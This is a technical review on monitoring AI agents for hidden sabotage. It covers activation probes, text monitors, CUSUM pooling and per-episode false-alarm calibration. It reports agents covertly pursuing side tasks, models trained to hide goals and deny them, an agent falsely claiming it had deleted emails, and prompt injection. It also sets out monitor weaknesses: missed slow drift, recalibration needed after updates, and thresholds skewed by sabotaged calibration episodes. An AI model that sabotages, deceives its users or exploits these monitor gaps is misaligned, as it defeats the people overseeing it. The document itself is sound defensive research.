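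The probes read activations only from a short exchange at the end of the transcript, not from the tokens in which the agent does its work. They can pick up information about the sabotage only because the model attends to the earlier transcript while it processes the inserted question. Pooling across tokens therefore covers only that exchange, whereas the pooling rules in the previous section combined scores from the text under examination.

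On the larger models, the four designs usually differ by less than 0.05 in AUROC. Kimi K3 is the exception. On its SHADE-Arena episodes, the covariance and axial probes reach 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the linear probe and 0.94 for the neural network. The better probes also have more parameters or combine the layers differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reading more tokens.

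### Probes against text monitors

The researchers compared the probes with language models that read the transcript and gave each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. These text monitors did not see the agent's reasoning or its system prompt. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, while the strongest text monitors reached 97.7% and 97.6%.

The differences are much larger at a low false-positive rate. The table gives the share of post-onset steps that each monitor flags on BashArena when it is allowed to flag 1% of clean steps.

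| Agent | Covariance probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 reading the text | The agent's own model reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% | 35% | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% | 51% | No usable threshold |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 48% | 76% |

If scores on clean and bad steps followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 98.0% would correspond to detecting about 72% of bad steps while flagging 1% of clean ones, close to the probe's 73% on the Qwen agent. Haiku's AUROC of 97.6% would correspond to 68%, but it detects only 35%. Much of this shortfall is probably because text monitors tend to give many clean steps the same very high score. Nemotron-3 Ultra gave a score of 100 to 1.03% of the clean steps in its own episodes, so any threshold that flags any steps at all flags more than 1% of the clean ones. A text monitor with a finer scale might do considerably better.

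Provider safety filters also complicate the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score about half of the Qwen agent's side-task steps on SHADE-Arena and about 5% of the clean ones. Because the researchers count a refusal as the highest suspicion score, that monitor cannot reach a 1% false-positive rate. The probes did not win every comparison, since GPT-6.1 Sol flagged more post-onset steps than any probe on Kimi K3's SHADE-Arena episodes.

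Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using the clean steps of the test episodes. A developer would have to set it using earlier data, so new tasks could produce more false alarms or fewer detections than the table shows. The 1% is also measured per step, not per episode.

The probes' performance also depends on the question. For BashArena, the researchers used "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" because the more general question used on SHADE-Arena produced false positives in long episodes. On the Qwen agent, the specific question raised the probes' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06. The best probe scores only 0.004 above Haiku, so it would have scored below Haiku with the general question.

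### How much of the episode one score contains

Once an agent has started a side task, the true answer to "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" stays yes for the rest of the episode. Asking this question can therefore make even a brief act produce a lasting shift in the signal, which is the kind of change the classical CUSUM assumes. In the Qwen agent's BashArena episodes with a side task, a test has about 38 steps on average to detect the shift.

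Hollinsworth and colleagues score each step separately, without combining scores across steps. This loses less information than it would if the scores were independent, because the activations behind the score at step 50 can carry information about all 50 steps. The model may therefore have already combined much of the evidence that a sequential test would add up. For the Qwen and Nemotron agents, that evidence excludes the agent's earlier reasoning, which their chat templates remove from the transcript before the probe reads it.

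How much a CUSUM could add depends on whether the probe's misses tend to repeat from step to step. If the probe misses 27% of post-onset steps at random, it would flag at least one of any three such steps 98% of the time, and combining scores would allow a much stricter threshold. If it instead flags every post-onset step in 73% of episodes and none in the rest, waiting for more steps would not help. Both patterns give 73% recall per step. The actual pattern is probably somewhere in between, because consecutive scores come from nearly the same transcript and the same question.

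### Side tasks that no single step reveals

In one SHADE-Arena scenario, the hidden side task concerns the proportion of airline bookings over the whole episode. The deviation lies in the total, so a judge can't label the bookings one at a time. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore left this scenario out, along with 11 private scenarios whose side-task steps are difficult to label individually.

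These exclusions make sense for a study of step-level detection, but they remove the episodes most like the billing agent's 60 faint steps, where adding up evidence should help most.

The evaluation also leaves out some misbehaviour of this kind in the remaining scenarios. In one of them, the agent allocates money to charities and has a hidden instruction to favour one recipient. Kimi K3 succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, but the judge that labels the steps marked an onset in only four. The evaluation excludes episodes without a marked onset, so 20 successful side tasks count neither as detections nor as misses.

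The judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, receives one step at a time, without the step's result or the agent's reasoning. When the researchers gave it the full transcript with the reasoning, it kept 83% of its labels in a sample from all 14 scenarios and 52% in a sample of difficult cases. Both samples contain more doubtful steps than a typical episode. When the judge was given the agent's reasoning for the step, its labels matched its original ones 97.3% of the time, weighted to represent all SHADE-Arena steps. The labels are therefore reliable for obvious acts but much less reliable when a step's meaning depends on the steps around it.

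This setup also differs from spontaneous sabotage because the agent acts on a written instruction to carry out the side task, and its activations can reflect that instruction. Counting the steps before the onset as clean guards against a probe that detects only the instruction, but the later steps may still be easier to recognise than if the goal had come from training. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight, and 63% on the worst. The models were answering direct questions about the goal in conversation, so these results don't show whether a probe would detect the same goal while the model pursued it during a long task.

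### CUSUM on an agent's outward behaviour

The most direct test of CUSUM on agent episodes uses only external signals. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports on 2,823 episodes with small Qwen and Llama models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey describes 770 of these as live runs with real tools in one passage and all 2,823 in another. Dubey deliberately injected most of the failures, including repeated actions, a series of tool errors, a changed goal and corrupted content.

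At each step, the monitor records a numerical summary of the text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and details such as the tool used and the length of the output. A recurrent network, fitted only to healthy runs, predicts these values from earlier steps. The step's surprise, qₜ, is the largest squared prediction error among the values, averaged over several such networks. The CUSUM is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + z(qₜ) − κ)

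where z puts the surprise on a standard scale and κ is a fixed allowance that pulls the sum down on ordinary steps. Text, uncertainty and actions each have their own sum, and the alarm depends on the highest of the three. A change that affects only the uncertainty values is therefore not averaged away with the others.

The increments measure how unusual a step is compared with healthy runs. They are not log-likelihood ratios, because Dubey never specifies how the signals behave during a failure. Using healthy runs as the baseline avoids the need for labelled failures, but harmless steps that are unusual also add to the sum.

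The main comparison is with a detector that has no memory and measures how far each step lies from the healthy average. Over 1,002 episodes with injected failures, the CUSUM monitor's lead depends on how long the episode continues after the onset:

| Steps after the onset | Lead in detection rate |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

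The theory predicts this pattern, but the two detectors differ in more than the CUSUM. One uses a network that predicts each step from earlier ones, while the other does not use earlier steps. Comparing the same surprise scores with and without accumulation would show how much the CUSUM contributes. In a simulated study, another kind of recurrent network outperformed Dubey's own once it was given the same three separate sums, so the choice of network is probably not the main source of the gain.

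Dubey does not say whether any of the 1,002 episodes are simulated. The same number appears in an analysis of a combined detector whose plots include a long-horizon simulator, so part of the 40-point lead may come from simulated runs.

Results on AFTraj-2K, a public collection of failed runs that Dubey did not create, fit the same pattern. Only 53 failures have at least nine steps after the onset. Of these, the CUSUM monitor detects 51% (about 27) and the memoryless detector 17% (about nine). Neither detects any of the failures with three or fewer steps after the onset, which make up 61% of the collection's 771 failures. Overall, the CUSUM monitor detects only 4.8% of failures at a nominal 5% false-alarm rate.

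At the same false-alarm budget, the monitor detected 57% of failures in long episodes by a Qwen agent and 38% in comparable episodes by Gemini. The number of steps after the onset also explains much of this difference. The median was eight steps for Qwen and four for Gemini. Among failures with similar numbers of steps after the onset, the monitor detected 56% for Qwen and 53% for Gemini.

On two collections of short episodes, the memoryless approach did better than Dubey's CUSUM monitor, with AUROCs of 0.848 and 0.665 compared with 0.777 and 0.556. An operator whose agents usually fail soon after something goes wrong would gain little from the CUSUM monitor.

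### Slow drift and unfamiliar models

In Dubey's experiments, every monitor that relied on the surprise at each step missed slow goal drift. This included the CUSUM, which Dubey introduces to catch slow drift, in which each step looks ordinary but small shifts persist. The monitor did detect 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of five collections.

The choice of score is probably the reason. The network predicts each step from the ones just before it, so when the agent drifts slowly, the prediction drifts too. The prediction error stays close to its healthy level, and the allowance κ keeps returning the sum to zero. A comparison with the agent's original goal might preserve the deviation. The only method that gave even a weak sign of slow drift compared the trajectory with itself over a longer span.

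The monitor also has to be calibrated on healthy runs from the agent it will monitor. When Dubey calibrated it on a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model with the same tasks and tools, its AUROC fell to 0.527, close to chance. Recalibrating it on the Llama model raised the AUROC to 0.885, so the Llama episodes did contain usable evidence.

Two of the study's strongest results, a 71% detection rate and an AUROC of 0.872, come from simulated telemetry. Dubey wrote the simulator to produce specific changes in certain signals, so these results show that the monitor can detect those changes. Dubey explicitly bases no claims about deployment on these results.

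The monitors did worse on failures that had not been deliberately injected. Among 30 runs at a high sampling temperature, 11 failed, seven of them by stopping without an answer. The monitors distinguished these 11 failures from successful runs no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.31 to 0.42. A five-line check for an empty or unfinished final step caught all seven runs that stopped without an answer. In a separate comparison, simple arithmetic checks on the agent's reported total caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 correct runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. When a developer can state exactly what a correct run must contain, a direct check can therefore be more useful than a monitor that tracks accumulated surprise.

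Dubey's monitor also gains little from token uncertainty, its only signal close to the model's internals. Removing token uncertainty from four collections left the monitor's AUROC unchanged to three decimal places. This test did not cover activations, and Dubey accepts that a developer who can read them should expect to do better.

### Predicting failure from activations

*Goal-Drift Probes*, presented at ICML in 2026, uses a linear probe on an agent's activations to predict a trajectory's failure three steps in advance. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent in ALFWorld, a text-based environment of household tasks, the probe has an AUROC of 0.989. With Llama-3-8B, the AUROC is 0.97 to 0.98.

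The probe might only be tracking how far the run has progressed, which could predict failure quite well if failed runs last longer than successful ones. When the researchers removed all linear information about the step number from the activations, the AUROC stayed at 0.939 or higher in every layer. Nonlinear information about the step number could remain, but a simple step count is unlikely to explain the whole result.

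On two new collections of runs, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91. This range is probably a better guide to performance in use than 0.989, although it is still high for a single step. The directions that predict different kinds of failure were also similar, with cosines of at least 0.79 (1 would mean identical directions), so one probe may cover several kinds of failure.

The abstract does not describe accumulating scores across steps. If the warning is already present three steps before the failure and persists, a CUSUM might detect it at a lower false-alarm rate than a threshold on one score. The CUSUM could also be redundant, as with FIBS, if each activation repeats the same information. An agent that loses track of a household task has no reason to hide it, so these results may not apply to an agent that conceals a goal.

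### Adding up movement in activation space

A conversation also has a path through activation space, and Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, measures its length. The aim of this single-author preprint is to detect users who lead a model towards a harmful request over several turns. At each user turn t, Kulkarni records the activation vₜ at the last token and computes

Cₜ = ‖v₂ − v₁‖ + ‖v₃ − v₂‖ + … + ‖vₜ − vₜ₋₁‖

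The idea is that an attacker first builds trust, then changes direction and finally escalates. Each phase moves the activation, which should make its total path longer than in an ordinary conversation.

Kulkarni gives a classifier the current activation and five measures of movement, including the path length, and flags a conversation if the classifier's probability exceeds 0.5 at any turn. On 797 synthetic conversations, adding the five measures raised detection from 76.2% to 93.8%, with false alarms on 3.5% of benign conversations.

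The path length is a cumulative statistic on internal signals, but every term in it is positive, so it also grows throughout a benign conversation. A CUSUM would subtract the movement expected in a clean turn and reset after a quiet stretch. Without that subtraction, a long harmless conversation can have a longer path than a short attack.

Kulkarni removed the turn number from the inputs because conversation length could mislead the classifier. But the turn number can still be calculated from two of the remaining inputs, the total path length Cₜ and the average movement per turn, Cₜ/(t − 1). Dividing the first by the second gives t − 1, and the classifier's decision trees can approximate that division. Conversation length may therefore explain some of the improvement.

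A classifier trained only on the synthetic conversations flagged 99.1% of benign conversations in a collection of real chats. After training on three sources, the best version detected 89.4% of attacks and falsely flagged 2.4% of benign conversations. Using the movement measures without the activation gave false-alarm rates of 57% to 74%, so most of the precision came from the content of the current activation.

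Detection improved when the attacker prepared for longer. When Kulkarni extended the phase in which the attacker changes direction from an average of 1.9 turns to 6.7, the share of attacks flagged before the first openly harmful turn rose from 22–26% to 66–83%. Extra turns add to the total movement, but they also give the classifier more chances to cross its threshold, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also tested only attacks by users on a model, and an agent's own sabotage could follow a much shorter path.

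### The highest token in an agent's transcript

*AgentDecept* scores every token an agent writes and uses the highest score for the whole trajectory, rather than accumulating scores across it. The agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated applications, averaging 16 turns, while messages or tool failures create pressure to mislead the user.

The researchers replay each of the agent's transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations at one layer. A developer could therefore use this method on an agent whose weights are unavailable. But GLM's activations depend only on the transcript, so the probe would miss an intention that left no trace in the agent's text or actions. In this respect the method is more like a text monitor than a probe on the agent's own activations.

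The maximum suits much of the deception in the benchmark. In one case, an agent used up its search quota, deleted no emails and then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones, so a single false sentence at the end is enough to identify the trajectory. The falsification probe detects all 37 trajectories with false claims at a threshold that 5% of neutral turns exceed. That threshold may be too lax in practice, because if turns were independent, more than half of clean 16-turn trajectories would exceed it at least once.

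Concealment is a harder test for the maximum. One agent completed the additions a user had requested, abandoned the deletions and reported only the additions. Every sentence of such a report can be true, so a reader can spot the deception only by comparing the report with the request. When the researchers combined probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation, the AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.943. The test set gained only two positive trajectories, so the fall mostly reflects extra false alarms or changes in ranking, and the data can't show how well the maximum detects concealment.

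### The experiment still to be done

None of these studies runs a CUSUM, an SPRT or an e-process on activation-probe scores to detect misbehaviour spread over an agent episode. Each has some of the necessary parts:

| Study | Signal | How it combines evidence | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | The agent's activations | Scores each step separately | Hidden side tasks |
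| Dubey | Outward behaviour | CUSUM | Mostly injected failures |
| *Goal-Drift Probes* | The agent's activations | No accumulation described | Failure at a task |
| Kulkarni | The model's activations | Adds up movement without a reset | Attacks by users |
| *AgentDecept* | Another model's activations | Takes the highest token score | Misleading reports |

The CUSUM loop detector by Duan and colleagues is the closest match in method, but it works within a single response and detects accidental repetition rather than sabotage. Dubey also cites *Doomed from the start*, a 2026 paper by Ruan and colleagues, which uses a series of activation probes to stop agent episodes that are likely to fail and doesn't address sabotage either.

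Much of the material for a direct comparison of pooling rules already exists. The 12 SHADE-Arena scenarios that Hollinsworth and colleagues left out are hard to label step by step, but this comparison needs only one label per episode. Researchers could score these scenarios with the FIBS probes and compare a CUSUM with the highest, mean and final scores. The final score would be an essential baseline, because the model may have combined the earlier evidence by then.

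Running 25 side-task episodes per scenario would give 300 in total, enough to distinguish detection rates that differ by about ten percentage points. The false-alarm rate would be harder to measure, because a 1% rate among 300 honest episodes means only three false alarms, so one unusual episode could noticeably move the threshold.

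## Calibration studies: how often the alarm sounds on clean episodes

Someone has to review every alarm, so an operator needs to know the share of clean episodes in which the alarm sounds at least once. Many of the studies above instead give false-alarm rates per step, turn or token, which look much lower. In the running example, a 1% rate per step meant at least one false alarm in 98% of clean episodes.

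In general, if p is the rate per step, n is the number of steps and the steps are independent,

per-episode rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and average run length = 1/p

The table applies this to 400-step episodes.

| Per-episode rate | Rate per step | Average run length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.026% | 3,800 steps |
| 5% | 0.013% | 7,800 steps |
| 1% | 0.0025% | 39,800 steps |
| 0.1% | 0.00025% | 400,000 steps |

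The last column also applies roughly to a CUSUM. Reducing false alarms from 4% of clean episodes to 1% requires increasing the average run length from 10,000 steps to 39,800, which means raising the threshold by about 1.4 nats. In the running example, that increases the mean delay from 114 steps to about 145.

These conversions fail when alarms cluster. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that without independence, a per-step rate of p is compatible with any per-episode rate between p and np, where n is the number of steps. At 1% per step, the alarm could sound in all clean 400-step episodes, or in only 1% of them if it sounds at every step of those and never in the others.

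An average run length can mislead in the same way. Suppose 10% of clean episodes have a high baseline and raise an alarm within 100 steps, while the rest would run for 11,100 steps on average. The average is still about 10,000 steps, but the alarm sounds in 13% of clean 400-step episodes, compared with 4% if every episode had the same average run length. For the reverse conversion, *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) derives that a false-alarm rate of at most α over H steps guarantees an average run length of at least H(1 − α). For a 1% rate over 400 steps, the guaranteed minimum is only 396 steps, because the false-alarm limit doesn't cover anything after step 400.

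### Setting the threshold from whole episodes

A developer can avoid these conversions by measuring the per-episode rate directly:

1. Fix the probe, the pooling rule and all their settings.
2. Run the complete monitor on clean episodes that played no part in training, from the first step to the last, with the same resets and warm-up as in use.
3. Record the highest value that the pooled score reaches in each episode.
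4. Sort these maxima, set the threshold at one of the highest, and raise an alarm only when a new episode exceeds it.

An alarm sounds during an episode if and only if the test statistic's maximum over that episode exceeds the threshold, so calibration requires recording only that maximum for each clean episode. The recorded maxima already reflect correlated scores, heavy tails and differences between episodes, so the developer doesn't have to model them.

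*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method, which sets thresholds on the maxima, with setting a separate threshold for each step. The monitor checks an image generator's 18 steps for signs that it is reproducing a training image. One of the monitor's two signals comes from the generator's internal activations. To keep the total false-alarm rate below 5%, the per-step method allows each step a rate of 5%/18. This is stricter than necessary because neighbouring steps tend to raise the same false alarms, and the actual total was about 2% with either signal. Thresholds set on the maxima gave totals of 4.4% and 5.0% for the two signals. Both methods caught over 99% of memorized images, but thresholds set on the maxima allowed earlier alarms.

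The per-step method also needs far more data: 359 clean runs here, compared with 19 for the maxima. For a 1% false-alarm rate over 400 steps, the same formulas give 39,999 and 99 runs.

Calibrating on pieces of an episode can also make the threshold too low. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents that schedule machine maintenance, compares thresholds set on short windows with thresholds set on whole trajectories. Its guarantee requires 19 trajectories for a 5% false-alarm target. On machines observed until they failed, the window thresholds gave an average false-alarm rate of 9.8%. The whole-trajectory thresholds met the target on both datasets that had enough trajectories.

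Tied scores can keep a monitor from ever raising an alarm. *PrefixGuard* (2026) monitors agents' traces and sorts each moment into one of a few risk states. At a 10% false-alarm budget, 25 of its 48 test runs never raised an alarm, because successful trajectories reached the highest-risk state so often that alarms on it would have exceeded the budget. In an earlier version of the analysis, a rounding error counted some tied scores as alarms, which inflated both detections and false alarms. The monitor worked well on one benchmark, catching 83.7% of failures with false alarms in 8.8% of successful runs.

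### How many clean episodes?

If a new clean episode comes from the same source as n clean calibration episodes, its maximum is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 maxima, so it exceeds the highest calibration maximum with probability 1/(n + 1). With 99 calibration episodes, a threshold at the highest maximum therefore gives a 1% false-alarm rate, averaged over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn.

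But the developer has only one calibration set and may want confidence in the result from that set. The true rate exceeds 1% only if all n maxima fall below the level that 1% of clean episodes exceed, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability drops below 5% at n = 299. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor whose threshold is already fixed. A developer who runs it on 299 fresh clean episodes without an alarm can claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. With one alarm, the developer needs 473 episodes to make the same claim.

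| Target per-episode rate | Episodes needed on average | Episodes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The two guarantees can lead to quite different thresholds. With 299 episodes, the average guarantee allows a threshold at the third-highest maximum, but the true rate then has a 42% chance of being above 1%.

Using only the minimum number of clean episodes also makes the alarm miss more sabotage. A threshold at the highest of 299 maxima has an expected false-alarm rate of only 0.33%. In the running example, a test on the 60 known steps catches about 30% of sabotaged episodes at that threshold, compared with 50% if the developer knew the exact threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. With 3,000 clean episodes, the developer can use the 21st-highest maximum and catch about 45%.

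*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* shows that setting thresholds on too few clean runs can cause many false alarms. In a synthetic check, the researchers gave each of 12 independent signals its own threshold, chosen to raise no alarm on two clean series. On new clean series, individual signals had false-alarm rates from 4% to 58%, and at least one signal raised an alarm 98.5% of the time. These rates are about what chance predicts, since a new series exceeds the higher of two others a third of the time on average. A developer who combines several monitors should calibrate the combined alarm rather than each monitor separately.

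### Why steps can't stand in for episodes

A set of 299 clean episodes gives 299 observations of whether an episode raises an alarm, even if it contains about 120,000 steps. Suppose that 100 clean episodes have 400 steps each, and 1% of all the steps raise an alarm. The per-episode rate is 1% if all 400 alarms fall in one episode, but 100% if each episode has four. Estimating uncertainty by redrawing whole episodes at random preserves this difference because each episode's alarms stay together. Redrawing individual steps loses it because the steps are no longer grouped by episode.

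The same reasoning applies to splitting data between training and calibration. If steps from one episode end up in both sets, the probe will have learned that episode's peculiarities, and its clean scores there will be less likely to set off a false alarm than those from a new episode.

Episodes of the same task may not be independent. Ten runs may all score high because of something about the task, so 300 episodes from 30 tasks can provide little more information about new tasks than 30 episodes, one from each, would. In that case, the developer should keep all runs of a task on the same side of the split and resample by task rather than by episode.

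### E-valuator

The procedure described so far works with any pooled score. E-valuator (Sadhuka and colleagues, first released in December 2025) combines it with an estimated likelihood ratio, aiming to stop agents whose final answer will be wrong. A verifier, either a language model or a trained scoring model, rates the run after every step. These ratings are external, not taken from the agent's activations, though the method would accept probe scores.

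For each step t, E-valuator trains a logistic regression that takes all the scores up to t and predicts whether the run will succeed. As with the classifier-based CUSUM, it then corrects the predicted odds for the mix of training runs:

Mₜ = (predicted probability of failure / predicted probability of success) × (share of successes / share of failures)

Because Mₜ compares whole score sequences, it allows for dependence between steps.

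If the ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would keep the false-alarm rate at or below α for an alarm threshold of 1/α. An estimated ratio loses this guarantee because it can average more than 1 on successful runs. Training a separate classifier for each step can also break the guarantee, because the expected next ratio on a successful run, given the steps so far, may not equal the current ratio.

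Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, had a similar problem using an e-process to decide when a model has written enough. With plain estimates of the mean and variance, the e-process stopped the model too early 12.4% of the time, against a 10% target. Cautious estimates reduced this to 8.3%.

Sadhuka and colleagues calibrate the alarm threshold on labelled runs. They fit the ratio on half of the runs, then set the threshold using the maximum of Mₜ in each successful run from the other half. They divide the permitted rate α into 0.9α for false alarms and 0.1α for the chance of an unlucky calibration set. At α = 1%, setting the threshold would need at least 765 successful runs, in addition to the runs used to fit the ratio.

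E-valuator was tested on six datasets of mathematics and general questions, with two tool-using agents and one reasoning model. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70. The table gives the results at a permitted false-alarm rate of 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches.

| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
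| Estimated ratio with a Ville-type threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The Ville-type threshold exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate on four of the six collections. Both calibrated methods stayed within it on all six, and E-valuator caught at least as many failures as the calibrated verifier score on every one. On HotpotQA, however, the calibrated score raised far fewer false alarms than permitted, which accounts for part of the gap in failures caught (36% versus 78%). Tied scores may be the reason for the low false-alarm rate, since the verifier there states its probabilities as text.

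Adjusting the verifier's probabilities to match observed success rates did not control false alarms either. Sadhuka and colleagues explain why with an example in which a perfectly calibrated verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. Even an alarm that sounds only when the chance is below 1% has a false-alarm rate of about 50%, because about half of all successful runs are in the first group.

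E-valuator also stopped failed runs earlier than the other methods. On a mathematics dataset with a permitted false-alarm rate of 30%, it stopped them after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the others. Many of those alarms came immediately after the first step, so accumulated evidence can't explain the whole gain.

A 30% or 40% false-alarm rate may be acceptable when the alarm is used to save computing time, but it would be far too high for detecting sabotage. E-valuator also needs labelled failures to fit the ratio. A developer can collect plenty of wrong answers but would probably have to stage examples of sabotage.

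### One threshold on the raw score

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, asked whether estimating the ratio is worth the extra work. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a verifier's safety score falls below a fixed threshold. They set it by risk control, which picks the most sensitive threshold whose false-alarm rate on clean calibration runs, plus a margin for chance, stays within the target. The CRC version guarantees that the false-alarm rate stays within the target on average, while the more cautious UCB version guarantees this with high confidence.

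They compared both with two versions of E-valuator, one using the 1/α threshold and one using the calibrated threshold. All four used the same scores and calibration data.

| Test | More failures caught | Earlier alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Calibrated E-valuator and UCB about equal | CRC and UCB |
| Harmful replies, purpose-trained verifier | CRC and UCB | CRC and UCB |
| Attacks over several turns, general-purpose verifier | Calibrated E-valuator | CRC and UCB |

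The 1/α version caught the most wrong answers in mathematics when the permitted false-alarm rate was low, but with the Mistral-7B model its false-alarm rate exceeded the guaranteed limit at targets of 5% and 10%. The other methods stayed within their limits in all the tests.

The simple threshold flagged wrong mathematical answers about halfway through, much earlier than E-valuator did. As in Itkin's experiment, the delays exclude missed cases, so they may exaggerate the simple threshold's advantage.

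Both papers compared E-valuator with a calibrated threshold on raw scores, and the threshold did much worse relative to E-valuator in the first paper than in the second. The quality of the scores may explain the difference. E-valuator did better than the threshold with the weak verifiers in its own tests and with the general-purpose verifier in the last row, but not with the verifier trained for the task. This fits the theory, because combining steps adds less evidence when the score is already strong.

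A better score can matter more than either method. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with Mistral's own token log-probabilities, the share of failures caught fell from over 90% to around 50% at a target of 30%.

### Auditing alarms based on activations

In an October 2026 paper, Gao applies these standards to activation probes. Before testing a monitor, Gao specifies what it predicts, when it reads the score and the unit at which an alarm has consequences. Gao then sets the threshold with 95% confidence on one set of units and applies it unchanged to another.

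Each probe must also be compared with a monitor that reads only the text available at the same moment. A model's activations are computed from what it has read, so someone with the same text, the model's weights and unlimited computing power could reproduce them. A probe that outperforms a particular text monitor therefore hasn't necessarily found hidden information. The FIBS comparison between probes and text monitors would not meet this standard, because the text monitors couldn't see the system prompt with the side-task instruction.

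The table shows Gao's results for four predictions. The combined monitor uses both text and activations.

| Prediction | AUROC, combined | Caught at 5% budget, text only | Caught at 5% budget, combined | False alarms at 10% budget, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 38% | 64% | 2% |
| The model will refuse | 0.935 | 61% | 72% | 9% |
| The agent will obey an injected instruction | 0.799 | 5% | 3% | 20% |
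| A browser agent will fail | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The third row uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain instructions planted by an attacker. Gao evaluates cases of ten attempts each by the agent, and a case has a false alarm if at least one safe attempt is flagged. A secondary probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

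At the 10% budget, the false-alarm rate was double the target. The main activation probe alone flagged 14 of 75 cases, which would happen less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The two sets used different user tasks, so the threshold set on the calibration tasks did not hold on the test tasks. The failure also depends on how many attempts make up a case. When Gao recalculated the combined monitor's rate with one, three or five attempts per case, it was between 11% and 12%, close to the target. Gao made this comparison after seeing the main result, and it involves few cases.

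In the fourth row, Gao had only 23 independent clean units for calibration. Even a 10% false-alarm budget requires 29, so the monitor raised no alarms, and Gao does not count this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

Activations still improved on the chosen text features for high-stakes inputs and refusals, although the improvement for high-stakes inputs is no longer statistically clear at the 10% budget. For the two agent benchmarks, Gao accepts only that the activations contain a usable signal. No monitor qualified as a valid alarm, but the standard included catching 80% of cases at both budgets, and some operators might accept 64%.

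The audit suggests that choosing a probe or pooling rule by AUROC can be a mistake, though it doesn't test accumulation over steps. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) and raised fewer false alarms (7% instead of 9%).

### What voids a calibration

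All these guarantees assume that new clean episodes resemble the calibration episodes. An update to the model can break that assumption, because the probe's weights were fitted to the old activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of probe on two open models and tested them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for private information degraded most often and probes for refusals least often.

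A drop in AUROC can understate the damage to an alarm. Across all updates, the median AUROC loss for high-stakes probes was only 0.014, but the median share of cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. In a targeted test, Duan repaired all 111 failing cases without labels by realigning the new activations with the old ones. The developer would still have to check the threshold, because the false-alarm rate can change even when AUROC does not. Switching to a different model is a larger change, after which Dubey's monitor fell almost to chance until it was recalibrated.

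A change in the mix of tasks can change the false-alarm rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose the alarm sounds in 0.5% of clean coding episodes and 5% of clean web-research episodes. With nine coding episodes for every research episode, the overall rate is just under 1%, but with equal numbers of each it is 2.75%. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text monitor's false-alarm rate at the 5% budget was 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. Longer episodes also give the alarm more chances to sound. If false alarms are spread evenly over time, a 1% rate at 400 steps becomes about 4% at 1,600.

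Sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, may change the spread of the scores. In the running example, a threshold of 4.05 on the highest single score gives false alarms in 1% of clean episodes. If a higher temperature increased the standard deviation by 5%, the rate would rise to 2.3%. Gao's AgentDojo agents all ran at the same temperature, so the audit can't be used to measure the size of this effect in practice.

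Some monitors adjust their thresholds automatically to keep the share of alarms constant. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) proves that such a monitor also adapts to real faults. If the score rises permanently by δ, the monitor raises about δ/η extra alarms in total, where η sets the size of each adjustment. With δ = 0.3 and η = 0.05, it raises about six extra alarms and then returns to its normal rate, even though the fault is still there.

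Deliberate recalibration avoids this if the developer knows that the new episodes are clean. The developer has to collect fresh episodes from the updated model, with the intended tasks, lengths and temperature, and run the entire monitor on each one. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 1% for each of ten task types, with 95% confidence in each, requires at least 2,990 episodes, or 299 per type. An undetected case of sabotage in the set can raise the threshold. This is most serious with the minimum of 299 episodes, where one sabotaged episode with an unusually high score would set the threshold by itself.

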